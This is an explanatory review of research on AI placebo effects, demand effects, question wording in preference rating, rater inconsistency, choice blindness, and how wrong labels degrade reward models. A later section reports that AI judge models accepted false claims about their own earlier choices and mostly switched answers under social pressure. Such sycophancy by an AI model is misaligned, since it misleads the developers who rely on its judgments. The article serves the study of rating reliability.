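A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. The AI placebo effect is a change in experience or performance that comes from believing an AI is helping when it is not. To test for it, researchers describe a nonexistent AI to participants and compare the results with those from the same task done without the description.

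Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, did this with word puzzles, in which people put scrambled letters in order within 45 seconds. They recruited 369 people for their first experiment and analysed 255, mainly because many of the others could not answer basic questions about the instructions. Each person learned that one of three things would happen:

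- The difficulty of the puzzles would not adapt to them.
- The puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers.
- An AI would watch them through their webcam, work out their stress level from their heart rate and facial expression, and choose puzzles to suit.

In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order. People who thought the puzzles adapted to their mistakes expected to do better than the group with no adaptation, and afterwards thought they had. The webcam story had no significant effect on either judgment. The mistakes group solved 71% of the puzzles, the webcam group 68% and the group with no adaptation 71%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

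People in the mistakes group could have checked the claim by watching whether an easier puzzle followed an error. They still agreed more strongly that the puzzles had adapted well than the group with no adaptation did.

In the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, after a short practice round that supposedly calibrated the AI. This time the webcam story raised people's expectations. They expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it, and afterwards they rated their performance with it more highly, but they solved 61% of the puzzles in both conditions.

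Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to produce the opposite effect by describing the AI as harmful. In a laboratory, participants with electrodes on their fingers pressed a key to identify which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half the trials, they read on the screen that an AI was adjusting the pace of the task to their stress. One group had read beforehand that this AI improved performance and reduced stress, and the other that it made performance worse, raised stress and was unreliable.

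Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. Both also did slightly better when the screen said it was on, answering 7 milliseconds faster on average and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. The description they had read made no clear difference to either result.

Part of the reason may be that people did not read carefully. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people the negative description and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI than without it. But they still expected to be faster and to do better overall, so careless reading can't be the whole explanation. Some participants said they expected this AI to help because AI generally helps people.

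The most recent of these studies, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), had 28 students click on targets with a much more familiar tool, an ordinary office mouse. "AI washing" means exaggerating a product's use of AI. For example, some mice sold as "AI-assisted" just have a button that opens a chatbot.

Each student used the mouse three times: once after being told it had no AI support, once with an AI that supposedly predicted and smoothed their movements, and once with an AI that supposedly read their heart rate and sweat through a sensor under the other hand. The researchers staged a small set-up error and displayed invented sensor readings to make the story convincing. The students expected to do much better with either AI, rating their chances at about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the plain mouse.

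The researchers then measured clicking performance using Fitts' law, a formula that relates the time needed to hit a target to its distance and width. The difficulty of a target in bits is

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance / width)

so doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Dividing difficulty by movement time gives a rate, which was about 5.5 to 5.6 bits per second in all three conditions. Errors, perceived workload and perceived usability did not differ significantly either.

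| Experiment | People analysed | Expected performance with the false AI | Ratings after use | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, word puzzles, one description each | 255 | Higher for the AI that adapted to mistakes, no clear change for the webcam AI | Same pattern for own performance, same workload | No significant difference |
| Kosch and colleagues, word puzzles with and without the webcam AI | 75 | Higher | Better own performance, same workload | No significant difference |
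| Kloft and colleagues, recognising letters | 64, of whom 58 for performance | Higher, even after a negative description | More answers thought correct, same workload | Slightly faster and more accurate |
| von Felten and colleagues, clicking with a mouse | 28 | Higher | No significant difference in workload or usability | No significant difference |

### How much do the placebo studies disagree?

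The studies report different results on whether a false AI improves performance, possibly because the improvement that Kloft and colleagues found was so small that the other studies would probably have missed it. The gain in speed was 0.12 standard deviations. A study of 28 people has only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a study would need about 550 people to have an 80% chance.

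The second word-puzzle experiment had a similar limitation. Kosch and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 2.8 percentage points in the share of puzzles solved. If the true difference were 0.7 points, as in the letter task, they would have needed roughly 1,500 people to detect it.

The improvement in the letter task may also be due to chance. If each of the 58 people counts as one observation, the average effect of 0.12 standard deviations is less than one standard error from zero. Kloft and colleagues got a clearer result by analysing more than 22,000 individual key presses. Their analysis of speed allowed some people to be faster than others overall, but assumed that the false AI affected everyone's speed equally. If its effect varied between people, the key presses provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

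Evidence for a real effect also comes from a drift-diffusion model that Kloft and colleagues fitted, which treats a decision as collecting noisy evidence until there is enough to choose. They estimated that people collected evidence faster when they thought the AI was on and waited for slightly more of it before answering, which would explain how they became both faster and more accurate. The model implied a larger effect on speed, of 0.74 standard deviations. A replication with several hundred people would be the best way to find out whether the improvement is real.

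The studies conflict less over people's experience than the table suggests, because they mostly measured different things. All of them used the same workload questionnaire, and none found that a false AI significantly changed reported workload. The positive results came from asking people how well they had done. Von Felten and colleagues asked about this only in one item of the workload questionnaire, on which participants rated each condition separately. Their other questionnaire was about how easy the system was to use.

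Interviews in the mouse study also gave a different impression from the questionnaires. Students described the predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster", and one said it had saved them from making large hand movements. A researcher who relied only on the interviews would have concluded that the false AI improved the experience. No student suspected deception, even when the interviewer asked directly.

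The usability result is also ambiguous. Scores out of 100 were about 83 for the plain mouse and the predictive AI, and 73 for the AI with the sensor. One standard test showed a significant difference between the three conditions, but von Felten and colleagues relied on another test, suited to data that don't follow a bell curve, which showed no significant difference. Resting a hand on a sensor for no reason could plausibly make a mouse more annoying to use, so an elaborate false claim may add an annoyance that offsets any placebo effect.

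The task could matter too. Most people have used a mouse for years and can see at once whether they hit the target, so they have little need to rely on a description. People solving word puzzles can't judge their performance as easily if they don't know how difficult the puzzles are. No study has given the same people both kinds of task, so this is a guess.

The mouse study's sample was narrow, with 96% of participants from science, technology and related fields. However, scepticism about AI among these students doesn't explain the results well, because it should have shown up first in their expectations, which rose by two points on a seven-point scale.

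### References, confidence and lists of functions

Real products contain many small signals about what an AI can do and how reliable it is. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several of these signals on 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants saw answers to nine search questions, on topics such as gun control and adult vaccination. For each question, everyone saw the same information, taken from Google's AI search summaries, but some saw it presented as AI-generated and others as ordinary search results. They rated whether it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and whether they would share it with a friend.

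People trusted the information slightly less, and were less willing to share it, when they thought AI had produced it. The result for sharing held up when the researchers checked it against randomly reshuffled group assignments, but the result for trust is less certain because its significance level changed.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the placebo studies, where mentioning AI raised expectations. Those studies compared help from an AI with no help, while Li and Aral compared AI with an established search engine. People may well expect an AI to help them click on a target and still doubt its answer about inflation. Von Felten and colleagues cite earlier research that found both reactions. Calling a program "AI" instead of "a computer" made it seem more competent, but in some uses also less fair and less trustworthy.

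Li and Aral then added features to the AI answers without changing the answers themselves.

- **Reference links** increased trust and willingness to share. They did so by about the same amount whether the links were correct or were broken, invalid or invented.
- **Confidence highlighting** marked passages the AI was sure or unsure about in different colours. It reduced trust, even when some passages were marked as highly certain.
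- **Ratings from other users** were random numbers. People trusted an answer less when between 5% and 35% of users had supposedly found it helpful than when the figure was between 65% and 95%.
- **An explanation of how AI search works**, copied from Google, had no effect on average, though it made people with less education more willing to share the answers.

The finding about links is the most worrying, because a broken link gives a reader no reason to trust an answer. A developer that trained a search assistant on such ratings could teach it to add references without teaching it to make them correct. Links significantly increased trust for three of the nine questions (police oversight, inflation and jobs lost to AI), but not for the other six, which included vaccines and climate change. People might check a reference more carefully when they have to act on the answer.

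Lower trust, as in the result for highlighting, is not always a problem. If an answer is partly wrong, a feature that makes people more cautious may be working as intended. Li and Aral measured how much people trusted the answers, so their results can't show whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether an assistant seems more intelligent or trustworthy if people see it do more things. They showed 270 US Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also added topic tags and a fact-check. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

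People who saw three functions described the assistant as having more functions, as expected, since a label on the screen showed the number. They did not reliably find it more intelligent or more trustworthy. The explanation made no clear difference to any of the six outcomes, and about a quarter of the people who saw it said afterwards that there had been no explanation.

One result would have looked like a success in isolation. Seeing three functions raised perceived intelligence by a small amount that counted as significant on its own (p = 0.043). But Mao and colleagues ran 12 such tests. If 12 independent tests all examined effects that didn't exist, the chance of at least one significant result would be

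1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

and after a correction for this, the effect on intelligence was no longer significant.

The study also shows how misleading correlations between questionnaire answers can be. People who thought the assistant had many functions tended to rate it as intelligent, with a standardised association of 0.60. If this association were entirely causal, showing three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.24 standardised units. The measured effect was 0.13, and the data are too imprecise to rule out either zero or 0.24. Some of the correlation probably comes from people who liked the assistant and gave it high scores for everything.

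This experiment varied the assistant's output as well as its description. The assistant with three functions produced more output, including a fact-check that people might have found useful, but participants did not clearly trust it more.

### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Many of the results above could be demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is caring can easily guess the expected answer when asked whether it is caring.

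The best-known demonstration in technology research is *"Yours is better!"* by Dell and colleagues (2012), who asked people in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India, to choose between two pieces of technology. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. When the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator, they were about five times as likely to do so. They still preferred the interviewer's version when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

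*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) measured demand effects by deliberately creating them in 11 standard economics tasks, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers explicitly asked participants to respond in a certain way as a favour, the gap was about 0.6.

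Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. Telling them did not change the results on average, and even offering people money to confirm the hypothesis generally had little effect.

These findings are compatible because the studies put participants under very different social pressure and measured their responses differently. Dell and colleagues' participants faced the person whose invention they were judging, while people in an online survey will never meet the researcher. Mummolo and Peterson measured the difference between two experimental groups, so any increase shared by both groups would cancel out. Dell and colleagues' participants could please the interviewer only by favouring one of the two options, so the effect of wanting to please could not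 cancel out.

Demand effects are therefore a bigger concern in some AI studies than in others. Li and Aral showed each person only one main version of the search results, and the people in their study had little reason to care what the researchers hoped for. The concern is greater in the mouse study, where a supervisor in the room read each AI's description aloud. The students' expectations rose by about 1.6 standard deviations, much more than the 0.6 that de Quidt and colleagues got by asking for a favour. Demand alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise, though a forecast about an unfamiliar gadget may be easier to sway than a decision about money.

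Much of that rise may not be bias, because people who are told that software will steady their mouse can reasonably expect to do better. Belief in the description becomes a problem for the study when it still affects people's ratings after they have used the system.

Kloft and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain their results, because people who read that the AI was harmful still did better with it. This rules out simple obedience to the description, but participants may have ignored the description and assumed that people who build an AI want it to work. A stronger test would use an interviewer who had clearly built a rival system.

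Demand is not a problem under Coyne's extension model, where guessing what the developer wants is part of the rater's job.

### What the usual controls can fix

A **sham system**, a fake AI given the same description as the real one, separates the benefit of a working AI from the benefit of believing in one. Suppose people rate their performance at 4.0 without AI, 4.5 with the fake and 4.8 with the real one. Without the fake, researchers would attribute the whole improvement of 0.8 to the AI, when only 0.3 came from what the AI did.

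Sham controls are rare. Kosch and colleagues found 27 relevant papers on placebos in a large library of computing research, and only four of them compared a working system with a fake one. They note that a fake may be impractical, unethical or easy to recognise. If people realise that the system does nothing, they rate it lower, and the comparison overstates the real system's benefit. In the letter task, 10 of 64 people said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, and another 27 had some doubts.

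Fakes are especially hard to make for chatbots, because a chatbot that does nothing can't hold a conversation. Researchers could use a crude chatbot such as ELIZA instead, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that descriptions had weaker effects on ELIZA than on the GPT-3 chatbot. A crude fake would therefore understate how much a description improves the ratings of a good chatbot. A better design would test each chatbot with each description, to show whether a description helps one chatbot more than the other.

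**Hiding identities** prevents a brand name or the word "AI" from affecting a comparison. HUMAINE and Arena both hide model names for this reason. In face-to-face studies, it also matters to hide who built each system. An interviewer who presents both systems as other people's work removes the pressure that Dell and colleagues measured. Signals in the answers can still affect the comparison, so an unnamed chatbot that adds invented references may still win because people can see the links.

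**A neutral script** gives everyone the same plain introduction, so differences between groups can't come from the wording. But it is unlikely to cancel what people already believe about AI. Participants in the letter task expected the AI to help even after reading that it would not. It is also hard to write a description that has no influence. In the mental health study, "This chatbot has no motives" was meant to be the neutral description, and 79% of the people who read it adopted that view.

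**Asking participants about their expectations before the task** at least shows how large the problem might be. Kosch and colleagues recommend asking both before and after the task, then adjusting the results statistically. This adjustment is less reliable than random assignment because expectations are partly accurate. In their first experiment, people who expected to do well solved more puzzles (a correlation of 0.25), and some of them were probably just good at puzzles. Adjusting for expectations would then also remove some real differences in skill.

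Measuring participants' performance avoids some of the problems with asking for their opinions. Von Felten and colleagues suggest using clicking tests to check products sold as AI-assisted, since false claims of AI assistance did not measurably change the test results. This works for a mouse, but there is no equivalent test for whether a chatbot is comforting or its tone is respectful.

Researchers may not always want to remove the effect of the description. Hiding the models' names is best when they are choosing which of two models to train further, because they need to know which gives better answers. But to predict how patients will react to a clinic's chatbot, they need to introduce it as the clinic will, because their reaction will depend partly on that introduction. Axios notes that the mental health study covered only a single session, so the effect could differ for people who use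 such a chatbot every day.

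## Experiments and repeat measurements on the rating task itself

The wording of a question, the work each answer takes and what raters think their answers are for can all bias ratings, even when nobody describes the AI system misleadingly. Researchers test for these effects by randomly assigning people to different versions of a task. They also check whether people who judged the same thing twice gave matching answers.

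### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested question wording with a driving game. Participants learned to steer a van across a grid. They lost a point or two for each move and gained one for each coin. The game ended when the van reached its destination, which earned 50 points, or hit a sheep, which lost 50. Participants then saw pairs of short paths and chose one from each.

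Two sensible ways to compare paths are by the points the van collected along the way (the partial return) and by the points its moves gave up compared with the best possible driving (the regret). If one path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, and another collects nothing but gets closer, the first is better by partial return and the second is better by regret.

The difference matters because training uses people's choices to infer how many points each square is worth. The algorithm uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with each path scored by either the points collected or its negative regret. If people favour getting closer to the destination but the algorithm scores paths by points collected, it may infer that the squares near the destination are worth points in themselves.

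Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to choose between paths by one rule, based on either points or regret. In the first, they showed each path's points or regret on the screen, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they trained people to calculate that quantity and gave them practice with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted people's choices, first in the comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

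| What the researchers changed | Choices that fit the points rule | Choices that fit the regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to calculate it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the last experiment, the comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Changing the question to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people about 10 points toward the points rule. Changing it to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect, probably because people already tended to judge by regret. In the training experiment, people who learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for people who learned the points rule.

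The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They tried two new questions, and neither significantly moved people toward the intended rule. They meant "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved them toward the regret rule instead. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the original game by voting among themselves. These mixed results suggest that designers should test a question before relying on it.

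In the original game, the wording also affected what an algorithm learned. The algorithm learned to drive near-perfectly more often from choices collected with either new question than from those collected with the ordinary one, provided that it assumed the matching rule.

Only nine people answered each question. The researchers had recruited 60 people for that experiment and removed 33 who misunderstood the game or preferred a path that hit a sheep. Each remaining person made about 48 choices, and the significance tests treated those choices as independent. With a within-rater correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, each group's choices would be equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. Chance would then typically shift the difference between groups by about 6 points, so the 10-point effect of the wording is less certain than it looks.

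Removals also complicate the training experiment. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the comparison group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the regret rule. The training may have taught people the game as well as the rule, and the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

All of these tasks involved paths on a grid, not chatbot replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training treats a reply as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the two rules. We therefore can't tell from their results how much it matters whether a rater chooses the "better" or the "more helpful" reply. The results are more relevant to AI agents that take many steps. If an agent deletes files without making a backup and nobody ends up needing them, raters could give opposite answers to a question about the outcome and a question about the decision.

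### Extra work and the knowledge of training an AI

Raters may also avoid answers that create more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of company greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right value for any they marked incorrect.

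People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more errors but wrongly flagged fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A rating form that asks for a reason only when someone rejects a chatbot's reply could likewise reduce rejections. Asking for a reason after either answer would remove the incentive to accept.

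Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't clearly improve accuracy either, though it was only £0.75. People who had been more favourable toward AI in an earlier survey missed more errors, but the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. The task had correct answers, so Beck and colleagues could count mistakes, which is not possible when people choose the reply they prefer.

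Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two papers by Treiman, Ho and Kool, from 2024 and 2025, which found that people often adjust their answers when they believe an AI will learn from them. People sometimes override their own judgment to teach the AI a norm they want it to follow. For example, a rater might enjoy a cruel joke but mark it down because they think chatbots shouldn't tell cruel jokes.

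This differs from a demand effect because raters are acting on their own wishes for the AI rather than on a guess about what the researcher wants. Whether it counts as bias depends on which of Coyne's three models the developer has in mind. Raters' views of what the system should do are what the developer needs if raters have authority over its behavior, but misleading if they are supplying evidence about what people enjoy. The effect could also create a mismatch between data sources, because paid raters usually know they are training an AI, while someone who clicks a thumbs-up button in a chatbot may not be thinking about that.

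### When one person gives two different scores

A person can answer a question without having an opinion on it, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The political scientist Philip Converse made this point in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. It partly reflects what the person values, but a different wording or context might have produced a different answer.

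Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain many answers of both kinds. They searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a conflict if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs conflicted (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, 240 of 673 did (35.7%).

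Some raters gave very different scores to identical or similar text. One PRISM participant wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching. A PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

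But the overall percentages count many differences that may be reasonable. In PRISM, both the prompt and the reply were identical in only 65 of the 136 conflicts. In most of the others, a person had given different scores to different replies, which is what participants were asked to do. In an appendix, the paper also reports a much higher conflict rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff. It doesn't clearly explain the difference. PRISM participants scored up to four replies to each opening message, though, so the larger set probably includes many pairs of different replies to one message.

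The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% is based on seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differed in meaning. In one of these, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the second asks for a more graphic account of abuse lasting several days. It is reasonable to rate the second prompt 20 points higher, but the 35.7% includes such ratings as conflicts. According to the paper's appendix, people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, which would be over 40% of the conflicts.

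The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a fairer estimate. People's scores within a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts, 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in an app, and only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The researchers' judgment that the pairs were equivalent is also open to dispute, because someone who doesn't know how reactors work might take "maximize reactor power output" for an ordinary engineering goal.

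### What the repeated greetings can show

To find out why scores changed, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM conflicts to 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled opinion. In the other four, the rater seemed to have misunderstood the task or not read the reply. For example, one person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

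In one example of a constructed preference, a person rated the same cautious answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model twice, scoring it 87 and 54. The person could plausibly have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, but nobody asked them.

The researchers classified each conflict partly by the content of the exchange. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they unsurprisingly classified all 18 conflicts over generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

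The 44 cases don't show how common such conflicts are, because the researchers selected only cases with scores at least 15 points apart. To estimate the rate, they would need to know how many identical replies received similar scores. Some scores may have changed because PRISM participants could see other replies while scoring. The same greeting might have got a high score next to a garbled reply and a lower one next to a warmer greeting. People may also take less care over a greeting than over an answer about abortion, so careless scores for greetings don't mean that their other scores are equally unreliable.

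### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict on harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect group decisions. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters that classified a prompt as harmful or not by majority vote. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

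However, this formula measures how much people's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, not whether they contradict themselves, and those prompts may differ in how harmful they are. For example, five prompts about weapons might range from mildly worrying to extremely dangerous. A strict rater who gives them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100 will look consistent, while a rater who gives them 10, 40, 60, 80 and 100 will look inconsistent, even if the second rater's scores match the danger perfectly and would be the same every time.

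Raters who score everything near the maximum have little room to be inconsistent. Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale for every prompt, but not for someone who scores harmless prompts near 0 and all dangerous ones near 100. This ceiling effect could explain much of the link between consistency and strictness, and removing the "inconsistent" raters may simply have left a stricter panel.

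The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels included only the more consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they included only the less consistent ones. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the 18.6% would combine both counts, and removing the less consistent raters would have flipped only about 11% of verdicts. If it has about 91 prompts, the 17 flips alone would account for the 18.6%.

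Asking the same people about the same prompts again would show who really contradicts themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a survey with reworded prompts, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of PluriHarms prompts. Average harm scores shifted significantly for one pair but not the other.

### Secretly swapping people's choices

In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues tested how well people know their own preferences. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers call this choice blindness.

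Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people rating AI replies. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's early preference data. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen reply on its own and asked for a written justification. Four of these pages per person, 200 in total, instead showed the rejected reply under a heading that labelled it as the participant's choice.

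Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed a reply that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu used language models to classify the justifications by which reply they seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand.

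| What the justification described | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reply the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reply that Wu had swapped in | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |
| The swap itself, which the person had noticed | 18 | 9.0% |

Despite these results, the original choices may still have reflected real preferences. To notice a swap, people have to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, after the other text has disappeared from the screen. A person could prefer the same reply every time they saw the pair and still not remember its wording a moment later.

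The justifications suggest that many people remembered something about their choice. Of the 111 justifications that described a particular reply without mentioning a swap, 62% described the reply the person had originally chosen. Some people may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not objected to any swap but described the manipulation after the task.

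The swaps also happened after people had made their choices, which a developer would already have recorded, so the experiment doesn't show that any label was wrong. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and don't object would still corrupt the training data, but that would happen only if a developer's software mixed up the replies and the developer relied on raters to catch the mistake. The experiment does show that a written justification is poor evidence that someone had a good reason for choosing a reply.

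More worrying for developers, Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But this figure measures agreement between different people. To find out whether a person's own choices are stable, researchers would have to show them the same pair again later and ask them to choose.

### Telling an AI judge that it chose the other reply

Developers can replace human raters with language models, so Wu gave 15 models a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate.

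Nine of the 15 models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Wu then repeated the test but had each model first give only the letter of its choice, without an explanation. This made four of the models significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Those models had apparently been catching the false claim by checking it against their earlier explanations.

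Social pressure had a much stronger effect. When a message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. This is another form of sycophancy, but it matters less for collecting labels than it may seem, because a developer can ask an AI judge once and record the answer without arguing. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind current ones, so newer models may switch at different rates.

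### Training reward models on wrong labels

Wu's third experiment tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data, swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. The reward models were based on the language models DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu then tested how often they picked the preferred reply in comparisons with unswapped labels.

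Accuracy fell little at first, dropping by only 0.9 percentage points for the DeBERTa model when 10% of the labels were swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

Arithmetic explains most of this. If a share p of raters prefer a reply, and a random share s of labels are swapped, the reply wins

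p × (1 − 2s) + s

of the recorded comparisons. The middle two columns of the table apply this to a reply that 70% of raters prefer, and the last column gives Wu's results for DeBERTa.

| Labels swapped | Recorded wins for the preferred reply | Its lead in log-odds | Accuracy lost in Wu's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | – |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 2.5 points |
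| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Randomly swapping labels shrinks the preferred reply's lead, but that reply stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so it falls only when the lead is small enough for chance to reverse it. A developer could compensate for a smaller lead by optimising harder, but it becomes harmful when the reward model starts to put replies in the wrong order. With 10% of labels swapped, the model already disagreed with one trained on the original labels about 11% of the time, and with 30% swapped, about 20%.

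Wu also had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to pick the best reply to each, and scored those picks with an undamaged reward model. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. The damaged models' own scores still rose as they had more replies to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two, even when the scores don't measure quality. A developer who watched only those scores would see apparent progress.

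Wu describes this damage as hard to detect with the usual accuracy test. In practice, a developer's test labels would probably come from the same raters and contain the same kinds of errors, so measured accuracy would fall faster than it did for Wu. But without clean labels for comparison, the developer might assume the choices were simply difficult.

Wu chose the error rates in this experiment rather than taking them from the human study, so it would be a mistake to combine its results with the 91% of unnoticed swaps. Real errors are also unlikely to be random. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did almost as much damage as swapping 50% at random, and raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. If raters share a bias, such as favouring long replies, their errors can reverse an order that random errors would preserve.

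### How much inconsistency is normal?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are real, especially when one reply is clearly better than the other. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same prediction. If someone prefers a reply with probability p and chooses afresh each time, their two choices will match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The choices should match 91% of the time for a lead of three points, where p is 95%, but only 61% of the time for a lead of one point, where p is 73%. A rater who contradicts themselves on nearly 40% of close pairs may therefore be behaving as the model assumes. Repeated answers are informative only with an estimate of how close the choice was.

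Developers could also model rater errors in more detail. For example, a reward model can include a reliability score for each rater, so that answers from people who often click at random count for less, and it can allow for some pairs being harder to judge than others. These methods work well when mistakes are random, because random mistakes pull every result toward 50% without favouring either reply.

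Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency isn't random, since the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient about harm. That evidence is weak, because their measure may not separate consistency from strictness. They argue more convincingly that a statistical model can't correct for the wording of a question or the position of a reply on the screen unless researchers have varied and recorded that factor. If every rater answered the same badly worded question, researchers couldn't detect the problem from the data.

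### Checking raters, and what it costs

Repeated items are the cheapest check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each person's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between so that people can't simply remember their answer. In their example, five people make 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, and 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

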